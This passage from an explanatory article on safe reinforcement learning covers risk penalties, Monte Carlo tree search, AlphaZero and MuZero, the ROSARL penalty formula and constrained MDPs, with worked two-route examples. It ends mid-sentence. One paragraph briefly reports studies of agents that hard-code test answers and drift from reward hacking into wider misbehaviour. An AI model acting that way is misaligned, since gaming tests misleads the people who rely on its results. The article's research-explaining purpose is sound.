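# Risk penalties and Monte Carlo tree search in safe reinforcement learning

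## Rewards, risk penalties and tree search explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid serious harm, both while it learns and once it is in use. To pursue both aims, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. A planning method called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then simulates possible futures to find behaviour that still scores well after the penalty. Engineers have tried versions of this combination in planning for robots and cars, in the simulated defence of computer networks and in the safety training of language models.

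### States, actions and return

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

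For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel across a room. The state is where the robot and the parcel are, the actions are steps in four directions, and the transition probabilities account for events such as a wheel slipping. The reward might be 50 points on delivery and −1 for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

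A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The return is the total reward over a run, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The same policy earns different returns on different runs because of chance, so the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest average return. The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards.

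### What the reward leaves out

This scheme accounts for harm only if the designer writes it into the reward. Suppose a vase stands on the robot's straight path. Going through it takes four steps and going round takes six, so the shortcut returns 46 and the detour 44 without discounting. The robot breaks the vase because the shortcut has the higher return, not because it malfunctioned or failed to learn, and a better learner would only find the shortcut sooner.

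*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. An objective that covers only the task gives the robot no reason to avoid damaging other things in the room, and listing them all would be impractical. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds on grids, includes one where a box is in the agent's way. The reward depends only on reaching the goal, so the agent loses no reward by pushing the box somewhere it can't be moved back from.

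Some dangers reduce the reward, but only later. One of the grids in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) has an item on the direct path that gives 5 points and then randomises 90% of the agent's subsequent actions. The detour returns 44, while the path through the item typically returns about 1. An agent that looked far enough ahead, with an accurate model of the item's effect, would avoid it without a risk penalty. Look-ahead would not protect the vase, because breaking it never changes the reward, so preventing that kind of harm takes a penalty.

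More capable agents behave similarly. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) lists recent studies of agents that hard-code the answers to tests, progress from reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended work) to wider misbehaviour, and learn harmful actions to earn task reward.

### Putting a price on danger

The usual remedy starts by adding a cost, a second number that records harm or danger at each step separately from the reward. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has costs for hitting obstacles or entering hazardous areas, speeding, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb, and leaving the permitted region. The height cost grows as the agent rises further above the limit. The speeding cost is the same at any speed over the limit, so an agent that is speeding can't reduce it by slowing down unless it gets back within the limit.

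The designer then folds the cost into the reward:

r′ = r − λc

Here r is the reward, c the cost and λ (lambda) the penalty weight, the number of units of reward that one unit of cost cancels. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price. If breaking the vase has a cost of 1, the shortcut still scores higher than the detour at λ = 1, 45 to 44. At λ = 3 it scores lower, 43 to 44. The two routes tie at λ = 2, because the detour's two extra steps reduce the robot's return by 2. A designer who sets λ therefore decides, knowingly or not, how many extra steps a vase is worth. With several kinds of cost, each gets its own weight.

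Because r′ is still a reward, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, and any method that maximises return, including MCTS, can work on it unchanged. The average penalised return equals the average return minus λ times the average total cost. A constrained MDP instead keeps the cost separate from the reward and limits the expected total cost.

### How the search tree grows

MCTS plans from the agent's current state. It needs a world model, which may be a simulator or a learned predictor of what each action leads to. The search builds a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are possible actions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, divides each round of the search into four operations.

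In selection, the search moves down from the root, choosing a branch at each state by a fixed rule, until it reaches a state with an action it has not yet tried. In expansion, it adds the state that action leads to as a new node in the tree. In simulation, it plays on from the new node to the end of the run, choosing actions at random in the original version. In backup, it returns along the same path to the root, adding one to each node's visit count and the result of the run to each node's total. A typical search repeats these four steps 1,000 to 10,000 times. The agent then takes the root action with the most visits and starts a new search from the state it reaches. Plaat notes that the visit count is a better guide than the average result, because a high average can rest on very few simulations.

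Much depends on the selection rule. The best known is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It gives each action the score

w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where w is the total result from the action so far (in a game, the number of wins), n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the state it starts from, and C a constant that the designer sets. The first term is the action's average result. The second is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries the action and creeps up while the search is busy elsewhere.

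Plaat works through a case with two actions, a and b, and C = 1. The search has tried each once; a led to a win and b to a loss. So a scores 1/1 + √(ln 2 / 1) = 1.83, b scores 0/1 + √(ln 2 / 1) = 0.83, and the search picks a. If a keeps winning, its bonus falls while b's rises. After ten visits to the parent state, b is ahead, 1.52 to 1.51, and the search tries it again despite its earlier loss.

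Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with enough rounds the search converges on the values of best play. It can need a great many rounds when the events that matter are rare. Plaat compares a slot machine that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1 to one that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second machine pays twice as much per play on average, but a gambler who tries it fifty times will probably never win. Likewise, if each simulation has a 1-in-500 chance of containing a crash, there is about a 90% chance that fifty simulations will include no crashes.

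### Training a network on the search

Random play is a crude way to judge a state, and DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a neural network instead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. The probabilities steer selection towards promising moves, and the value replaces the random playout.

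Training runs in a loop. The program plays against itself and searches before every move. Each search starts from the network's probabilities and returns better ones, based on how often it visited each move. Suppose the network gives a move 20%, but 480 of the search's 800 simulations go through it; the search's figure is then 60%. The program draws its move from the search's probabilities, plays the game out and records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then it adjusts the network to reduce

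(z − v)² − π · log p

where v is the network's value, p its move probabilities and π the search's probabilities. The squared term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, and the other pulls the network's 20% towards the search's 60%. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's parameters small.) The adjusted network guides the next searches, which improve on it again. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

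AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, but a robot has no such rules to work from. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns a model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) builds this model from three functions. A representation function turns the agent's observations into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. A prediction function gives a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs on these predictions, and training fits them to the search's choices and to the rewards and returns that follow. By the end of training, MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which is almost no search, so the policy does learn what the search finds.

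MuZero's internal state only has to carry what helps to predict reward, value and policy, so it need not describe the whole room. If breaking the vase has no effect on the reward, the model may leave the vase out. A penalty for breaking it that is added only at the planning stage would then not work, because the search relies on a model that doesn't contain the vase. The designer therefore has to include the penalty while the model is being trained.

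### Where the penalty enters the tree

In chess the only reward comes at the end of the game. MuZero's backup also handles rewards along the way, and a penalty can enter there. When a simulation stops after l steps, the search credits the first action on the path with

G = r′₁ + γr′₂ + γ²r′₃ + … + γˡv

which is the discounted reward of every step on the path, plus the network's value for the state where the path stops. Schrittwieser and colleagues use the plain reward r; the recipe puts r′ in its place.

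If the third step of a path carries a penalty of 10 and γ is 0.9, the backup subtracts 10 from the return for the third action, 9 from the second and 8.1 from the first. A distant danger therefore lowers the value of every action that leads to it. The tree stores averages, so the size of the drop depends on how often simulations reach the danger. If one in four simulations through the first action reaches it, that action's average falls by about 2. The average recovers as the search selects the bad branch less often. It should recover, because walking towards a cliff does no harm to an agent that reliably turns before the edge. If the danger occurs by chance and no later choice can avoid it, the average stays low.

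The tree search accounts for dangers beyond the end of the path only through the network's value estimate, v, so the returns used to train the network must include the risk penalty too.

Very large penalties make it harder for the search to distinguish between safe actions. Before the selection rule compares actions, MuZero rescales all values so that the worst in the tree becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. If the worst value is 0, two safe actions worth 6 and 8 rescale to 0.75 and 1. Adding a branch worth −92 changes these to 0.98 and 1. The search still avoids the bad branch, but the gap between the safe actions is now so small that the search relies for longer on the probabilities the network initially assigned to them.

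### A recipe with many versions

This is a general approach rather than one standard algorithm, and its users disagree about the quantities and even the order of the steps. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes the same variety among tree searches for constrained MDPs, which differ in how they encode and enforce constraints.

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Mo, Pei and Wu, 2022) is fairly close to the plain version. A risk estimator checks each action that the learning agent proposes. If the coming state looks dangerous, a tree search looks for a safer policy, with an extra reward term for risky actions. In random overtaking scenarios, the method learned faster and drove more safely than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*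 (2020), the search produces a collision-avoidance strategy, and a separate function, fitted to the driving policy in use, determines when that strategy takes over. *Safety-Critical Multi-Agent MCTS for Mixed Traffic Coordination at Unsignalized Roundabout* (2025) coordinates several automated cars among human drivers, and combines the search with a layered assessment of the risks between cars, drivers and road. A good result for one of these designs is weak evidence for the others, since the penalty, the model and the moment at which the search runs can all differ.

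A small example shows how the approaches to risk differ. An agent must choose between two routes. Route A gives a reward of 4 and never fails. Route B gives a reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.2, and each failure incurs a cost of 1.

Researchers hold four views on how the agent should choose a route. The first is to penalize risk by subtracting a penalty for Route B's failures from its reward, at a rate the designer sets. The second is to limit expected harm, so that the agent may use Route B only as often as a cap on average harm allows. The third is to control the worst outcomes by judging Route B on its bad runs instead of its average. The fourth is to block unsafe actions, so that if Route B counts as unsafe, the agent never considers its reward of 10.

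## The case for charging a penalty for risky actions

The argument for a penalty starts from the reward hypothesis, stated in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, that anything people mean by a goal can be written as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that behaves dangerously has the wrong reward function, and the designer should repair that function instead of adding a second objective. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", makes this argument. It adds that a separate cost function can be as hard to write as a reward function and changes what the agent optimises. A cost function also needs a limit, and designers often set it so high that the agent still does harm quite often.

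A penalty leaves the learning algorithm and the tree search unchanged, and it suits agents that look ahead. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that engineers usually know which states count as violations, such as a car being on the wrong side of the road or a patient's blood glucose spiking. An agent with a good model can first encounter the penalty in simulation, while an agent without a model has to enter some of these states before it learns to avoid them.

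### What the agent pays for

The simplest penalty is applied once, when the agent reaches an unsafe state. In the two-route example, the agent receives a penalty of λ each time Route B fails. The designer only has to recognise failures after they happen, but the agent learns slowly because four in five runs on Route B succeed and incur no penalty.

The designer can instead penalize the risky action itself. A penalty of 6 for every choice of Route B is equal on average to a penalty of 30 for every failure, since 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the agent receives it the first time it chooses that route. To set this penalty, though, the designer has to know beforehand how risky Route B is. The speeding cost in *CRAX* and the extra reward term that Mo and colleagues use for risky driving both penalize the behavior whether or not a crash follows.

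If the designer doesn't know the risk, the agent can learn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an early method of this kind, called "intrinsic fear". It addresses a fault in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the return of each action and train on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of it drop out of the store, the network forgets them, and the agent eventually repeats the disaster. A large negative reward doesn't prevent this, because the agent forgets that too.

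Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, with a memory of its own. Whenever a run ends in catastrophe, the program files the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of each, and learns to output the probability F that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. The Q-network then learns towards

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

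which is the usual target (the reward plus the value of the best next action) minus a charge that grows with the predicted danger.

In one test problem, a player walks on a hill and earns a reward at each step equal to their height, but there is a fatal drop past the top. The ordinary network soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it began always walking uphill and kept dying. With λ = 40 and a danger zone of five steps, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, five steps of warning came too late, so Lipton and colleagues widened the zone to 20. The method also raised scores in three Atari games, although in one of them, Seaquest, the agent lost lives about as often as before.

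They also proved a limit on how much reward the fear penalty can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy that is best without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, then the policy that is best with the penalty earns at most λε less reward per step on average. This is because the original policy is still available and its penalties average at most λε per step, so the new policy must do at least that well after penalties. The guarantee weakens as λ grows. At λ = 0.5, the value in the Atari games, the loss is guaranteed to be no more than 0.1 if the original policy spends at most a fifth of its time in the danger zone. At λ = 40, the same guarantee requires it to spend at most one step in 400 there.

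### Penalties that change nothing

Some additions to the reward have no effect on which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. Suppose the designer assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, and gives the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is −Φ of the starting state, provided the potential is 0 wherever a run ends. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was.

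The agent later gets back a penalty built this way. Suppose the edge of a cliff has a potential of −20, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The agent loses 20 when it steps up to the edge and regains 20 when it either steps away or falls, because a fall ends the run and returns the potential to 0. The penalty may help an agent learn faster if the best policy already avoids the cliff, but it can't deter the agent if the best route under the task reward runs along the edge.

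Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some MDP. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper describe a bicycle-riding agent that went round in circles because it was rewarded for heading towards its goal and not penalised for heading away. A risk penalty is meant to change the best policy, so it has to be one of these other additions, and the designer loses the general guarantee that the rest of the agent's behaviour will stay the same.

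### How large the charge must be

In the two-route example, Route A is worth 4 and Route B is worth 10 − 0.2λ, which drops below 4 once λ exceeds 30. That threshold is the reward gap of 6 divided by the probability of failure, so it rises steeply as failures become rarer. If Route B failed once in 1,000 runs, the threshold would be 6,000.

Few designers know the gap and the probability in advance. For deterministic systems, Thomas and colleagues found a sufficient penalty that depends on neither. They assume that every task reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that once a disaster becomes unavoidable, it happens within H steps. For example, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time will soon hit them. After a disaster, the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives a penalty K at every step.

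Now compare the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps before it starts to pay K. With discounting, that is worth at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever, and even at the lowest reward that is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action always wins if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for K gives

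K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and disaster within 10 steps, γᴴ is about 0.904, so the penalty K must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106. This penalty applies at every step from the disaster onward, which makes it equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of disaster, compared with a maximum of 100 for a lifetime of perfect reward.

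The required penalty is sensitive to how far ahead the agent looks. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same agent needs a penalty of 1.87 per step, or 193 if disaster can take 50 steps to arrive. A distant penalty has little effect on a short-sighted agent unless it is very large.

In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, the program set K by this formula, using the rewards seen so far, and trained the policy partly on ten-step predictions from a set of learned models. On four simulated walking and running robots, the method earned returns comparable to those of several safe-learning methods that used no model, with far fewer violations. In the safety proof, the agent assumes the worst outcome that its models predict. In practice this made the agent too cautious to explore, so the program averaged over the models instead.

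*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more general conclusion for deterministic systems. If there is an upper limit on how long an agent can delay failure once it has become unavoidable, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy avoid failure wherever it can be avoided. Any larger penalty also works and does not reduce task performance, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. The sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure, so the paper recommends applying it as early as possible on the way to failure.

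The penalty needed depends on the task reward as well as the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for reaching the right orbit and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to rise to 111, because a satellite that could no longer avoid failure could still collect reward as it passed that height. When the reward was reduced for speed and thrust, the penalty had to be 136, because flying safely now lowered the total reward.

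A very large penalty can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem unstable, as Massiani and colleagues warn, even if larger penalties do no harm in theory. In a search that rescales its values, it also makes safe actions harder to tell apart. It is therefore better to use the smallest penalty that works.

### ROSARL's formula

*ROSARL* tries to compute that smallest charge, including when outcomes involve chance. It covers undiscounted tasks that end in a final state, where some final states are unsafe. A policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every state, even if that probability stays above zero. An agent that ends in an unsafe state receives a special reward instead of the usual one, and the paper tries to determine how low that reward has to be.

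The formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach a final state, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. Controllability, C, is a measure of how much the agent's choices matter to safety. For any two policies, take the difference between their probabilities of ending safely, at the state where that difference is largest. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 0 when the agent's choices have no influence on safety, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues give it as 1 for tasks without chance. The Minmax penalty is then

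(R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C

or R_MIN, if that is lower, where R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards. The reasoning is roughly this. A reckless policy can out-earn a safer one by at most R_MAX − R_MIN per step, for about D steps. The safer policy fails less often, by a margin of at least C. A charge of (R_MAX − R_MIN)D/C, saved with probability C, cancels the largest gain that recklessness could bring.

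The paper illustrates the formula with a "chain-walk" of four states. From the start, one action leads to the goal in two steps and the other leads to an unsafe state in one. Every step has a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also earns −1, the best policy is to go there, since a return of −1 is higher than the −2 for reaching the goal. Any reward below −2 for the unsafe state makes the agent walk to the goal instead. With D = 2, C = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives this threshold of −2.

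Adding chance, through a probability p that disturbs the moves, lowers C to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4, C is 0.2, and dividing by it makes the penalty five times as large. Neither a penalty based on D alone nor one based on C alone was always enough, and D alone did worse.

Taken literally, the definition of C makes the formula break down when two policies are equally safe. If the two-route example had a third route that never fails and gives a reward of 5, the policies "always A" and "always the new route" would be equally safe. The smallest difference between two policies would then be zero, and so would C, even though the agent would have more control than before. The natural fix would be to leave out pairs of equally safe policies.

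### Testing the formula on two routes

According to the theorem in *ROSARL*, if the reward for failing is below the Minmax penalty, the best policy is safe whatever the task rewards are, and if it is above, the best policy is unsafe. Together, these two results would make the formula exact.

The original two-route example satisfies the theorem's conditions. Rewards range from 4 to 10, each run lasts one step, and the two policies end safely with probabilities 1 and 0.8. So D = 1, C = 0.2, and the Minmax penalty is (4 − 10) × 1/0.2 = −30.

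A failure now earns the special reward x instead of the usual 10, so Route B is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2x, or 8 + 0.2x. This is less than Route A's 4 when x is below −20, which agrees with the earlier threshold because a reward of 10 less a charge of 30 is −20. At x = −25, Route B is worth 3 and the best policy is the safe one, even though −25 is above −30. The first part of the theorem therefore holds here, but the second part fails. Other task rewards between 4 and 10 would not make the second part hold, because the example already pairs the lowest reward for safety with the highest for risk. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but it is 50% larger than necessary.

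A later version of the theorem is weaker. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works regardless of the task rewards, and use D and C only to set lower and upper bounds on it. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The two-route result is compatible with this version.

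### Learning the penalty during training

Computing D and C requires knowledge of every policy, which a learning agent doesn't have, so the practical algorithm in *ROSARL* uses the agent's value estimates instead. It tracks the lowest and highest rewards and state values so far, all starting from 0. When the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest value minus the highest (−8 if values have ranged from −3 to 5), or the lowest reward if that is lower. This penalty then lowers the value estimates of nearby states, which can make the next penalty larger.

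This rule leaves out C. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect repeated accidents to make up for that by pushing the lowest value down until the penalty is large enough. This may not happen in the two-route example. If the agent's estimates settle at the true averages, the highest recorded value is 10 and the lowest is the initial 0, so a failure earns −10. Route B is then worth 8 − 2 = 6, which still beats Route A, so the agent keeps failing in a fifth of its runs. A streak of failures early in training might push the penalty lower, but the rule does not guarantee that it reaches the −20 that the example requires.

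The rule did better in the published experiments, where values could fall below zero more easily. In the Lava Gridworld, an agent must get around a wall to a goal without stepping in lava. It earns 1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random move replaces its chosen move with probability 0.25. The researchers first tried fixed penalties between 0 and −5. Agents with small penalties ended their runs in the lava, while large penalties slowed learning. The learned penalty struck a good balance between safety and learning speed. When the researchers raised the probability of a random move to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often than it did without random moves, because it started right beside the lava.

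The harder test used Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks. A robot with a distance sensor has to reach a goal among obstacles, and earns reward for getting closer as well as for arriving. The researchers made the task stricter by ending the episode with a reward of −1 after any collision. They trained a standard algorithm, TRPO, with and without the learned penalty. They also trained two methods that limit cost, CPO and a version of TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier (a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts itself), and set the limit to zero for both. They trained each method ten times.

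With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often than with any of the other three methods, and it still reached its goals. Its returns were lower because robots trained with the other methods had learned to rush towards the goal, collecting reward for progress until they hit something. Plain TRPO in effect trained with a fixed penalty of 1 per collision, which was evidently too small for this task. The experiment is good evidence that scaling the penalty to the agent's own values works better than guessing it carelessly. In a simpler task with one large pillar, random disturbances of the robot's actions made little difference to failures or returns.

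Nangue Tasse and colleagues name two limits of their method. It covers only unsafe states that end the run, so it doesn't penalize damage after which the agent carries on. It also treats every unsafe state as equally terrible, which makes agents very cautious and prone to long detours. They note that breaking a vase is less bad than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty by severity in future work. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the core of the rule, using the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values as the penalty. They stress that it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

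### Agents that keep some randomness

All these thresholds assume that the agent always takes the highest-value action. Many current algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The bonus, weighted by a "temperature" α, keeps the agent exploring. It also gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty can reduce the risk to exactly zero.

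In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved an approximate safety guarantee for deterministic systems. They call a policy δ-safe if, wherever failure is still avoidable, it gives each action that would make failure inevitable a probability of at most δ. For any δ above zero and any temperature, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy δ-safe and brings it as close as the designer likes to the best policy that never takes such an action. Once δ is small enough, the policy's most likely action is always safe, so a designer can train with randomness and then deploy an agent that takes only the most likely action.

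The two routes show how much this adds to the charge. With an entropy bonus, the agent picks Route B with probability

1 / (1 + exp((0.2λ − 6)/α))

At a temperature of α = 1 and a penalty of λ = 31, just over the old threshold, the agent still takes Route B in 45% of runs. Reducing that to 1% requires a λ of about 53 at α = 1 and about 145 at α = 5. The penalty has to grow with the temperature. Massiani and colleagues found the same in a grid world with a cliff, where a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

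With a large enough penalty, the randomness helped the agent avoid danger. Fewer actions are safe in states close to danger, so an agent that earns a bonus for varying its actions stays away from those states. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum to lean towards 40°, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90°. At higher temperatures the agent held the pendulum closer to upright, and the trained policy withstood stronger disturbances than any in its training. A hopping robot also became steadier but slower, and in some cases it learned to stand still, which earned it the reward for not falling over.

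### When some risk is acceptable

The guarantees for large penalties concern avoiding failure as far as possible. A designer who can accept a few failures faces a different difficulty. Massiani and colleagues analyze a case from 2021 in which the agent may either stay put for no reward or take a reward of 1 and fail. The best policy within the permitted risk is to take the reward one time in ten. That policy is optimal only if the penalty is 10, but then both actions have the same value, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that never does.

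The same thing happens in the two-route example. Suppose the designer would accept failure in one run in ten, which means taking Route B half the time. The agent always takes Route B when λ is below 30 and never does when λ is above 30. At exactly 30, both routes have a penalised reward of 4, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split to taking Route B every time.

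## The case for a limit on expected harm instead of a penalty

A designer who will accept one failure in ten runs can't state that limit as a penalty weight. They have to guess how much reward to subtract for each failure, train the agent, count its failures and guess again. Supporters of constraints would rather let the designer set the acceptable rate of harm and have the algorithm find the best policy within it.

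### Stating a limit or setting a price

Many requirements already come as numbers, such as a maximum failure rate or a memory budget. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers of deep-learning systems should use such numbers directly whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. The meaning of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer of the two-route example doubled every reward, the weight at which the agent changes routes would double from 30 to 60, but a limit of one failure in ten would mean the same as before. Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight suited to one task or network often fails on another.

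Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard penalty weights are to tune on a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more, so none met the 70% target exactly. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an algorithm that adjusts its own weight, and 15 of them worked. That algorithm classified 84% of cases correctly, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might well have found a suitable weight, so the experiment is evidence only that fixed weights take more tuning.

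Limits also make it easier to hold a designer to account. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Raising a limit from 0.1 to 0.15 openly changes the requirement, and anyone who counts the agent's failures can check whether it complies. The limit may still be too lax, which was one of the complaints about cost functions in *ROSARL*. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a penalty is the more natural choice for soft preferences, where nobody can name a threshold.

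### The constrained MDP and its Lagrangian

The standard reference for decision problems with limits is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function alongside the reward function and a limit d on the expected total cost. The task is to

maximise Return(π) subject to Cost(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, and Return and Cost are averages over all the runs it could produce.

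In the two-route example each failure costs 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and the designer's limit is d = 0.1. Suppose the agent takes Route B with probability p and Route A otherwise. Its expected return is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 0.2p. The limit allows p to be at most 0.5, and the return rises with p, so the best policy takes each route half the time, for an expected return of 7. An agent that couldn't randomise would have to take Route A, for a return of 4, because always taking Route B breaks the limit. The best policy in a constrained problem often has to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't.

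The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine return and cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = Return(π) + λ(d − Cost(π))

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L and the weight λ ≥ 0 that minimises it. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the search for a policy is the same penalised problem as before. The designer now sets d instead of the weight, which the algorithm finds.

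For the two routes, L equals 4 + 0.1λ + p(6 − 0.2λ). If λ is below 30, the best choice is p = 1, and L is 10 − 0.1λ. If λ is above 30, the best choice is p = 0, and L is 4 + 0.1λ. The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the minimum is where they meet, at λ = 30. L is 7 there, which equals the return of the best policy within the limit. The weight of 30 is also the return the agent gains per unit of extra permitted cost. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would allow p = 0.55 and a return of 7.3, which is 0.3 more (30 × 0.01).

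### Why no fixed weight singles out the best policy

At λ = 30, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so even a designer who knew this was the right weight could not use it to obtain the even split.

Ramirez and colleagues give a case where no penalty weight makes the right answer optimal, even as a tie. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. A penalty changes the task to minimising cos x + c sin x, where c is the penalty weight. For any c below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any c above 1 it is at x = 0, which is needlessly strict. At c = 1 these two endpoints both score 1, while the correct answer scores a worse 1.37. A weighted sum misses solutions in this way wherever the curve of possible trade-offs bends inwards.

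This stronger objection doesn't apply to a constrained MDP if the agent may randomise. As *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) points out, the possible combinations of cost and return then form a convex set, so the curve has no inward bends. The objection does apply if the agent has to choose a single route. A Route C that gives a reward of 6 and fails with probability 0.1 would be the best single route under the limit of 0.1. But it beats Route A only if λ is below 20, and Route B only if λ is above 40, so no weight ever selects it. Some planners do have to choose single actions. For example, *ConstrainedZero* (2024), an AlphaZero-style planner that estimates the probability of failure with a neural network, computes policies without randomness.

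### Adjusting the weight during training

An algorithm can find λ by trial and error. After each round of training it measures the cost and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Cost − d))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

In the two-route example, with η = 1 and λ starting at 0, the agent at first always takes Route B. Its expected cost is 0.2, so λ rises by 0.1 per update and takes 300 updates to reach 30. Once λ passes 30, the agent switches to Route A, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls until the agent switches back. Over the later part of training, the agent takes each route about half the time, so its failures average one in ten. But each policy always takes the same route, so the agent left when training stops will always take A or always take B rather than split evenly between them.

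Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the same delay and oscillation in practical algorithms. They add a correction that applies only while the agent exceeds the limit. To avoid overshooting, the correction is weaker where changes to the policy have a larger effect on the cost. In a simulated navigation task, the method took an average of 3.1 training epochs to return to the limit after a violation, compared with 7.1 for a standard Lagrangian method. For a four-legged walking robot, the figures were 5.2 and 14.0. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the updates to λ when they oscillate, though this adds more settings to tune.

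### Charging only for the excess

Supporters of penalties can reply that a fixed weight fails here only because it charges for all harm, including the harm that the designer has accepted. Suppose the penalty applies only above the limit, so that the agent maximises

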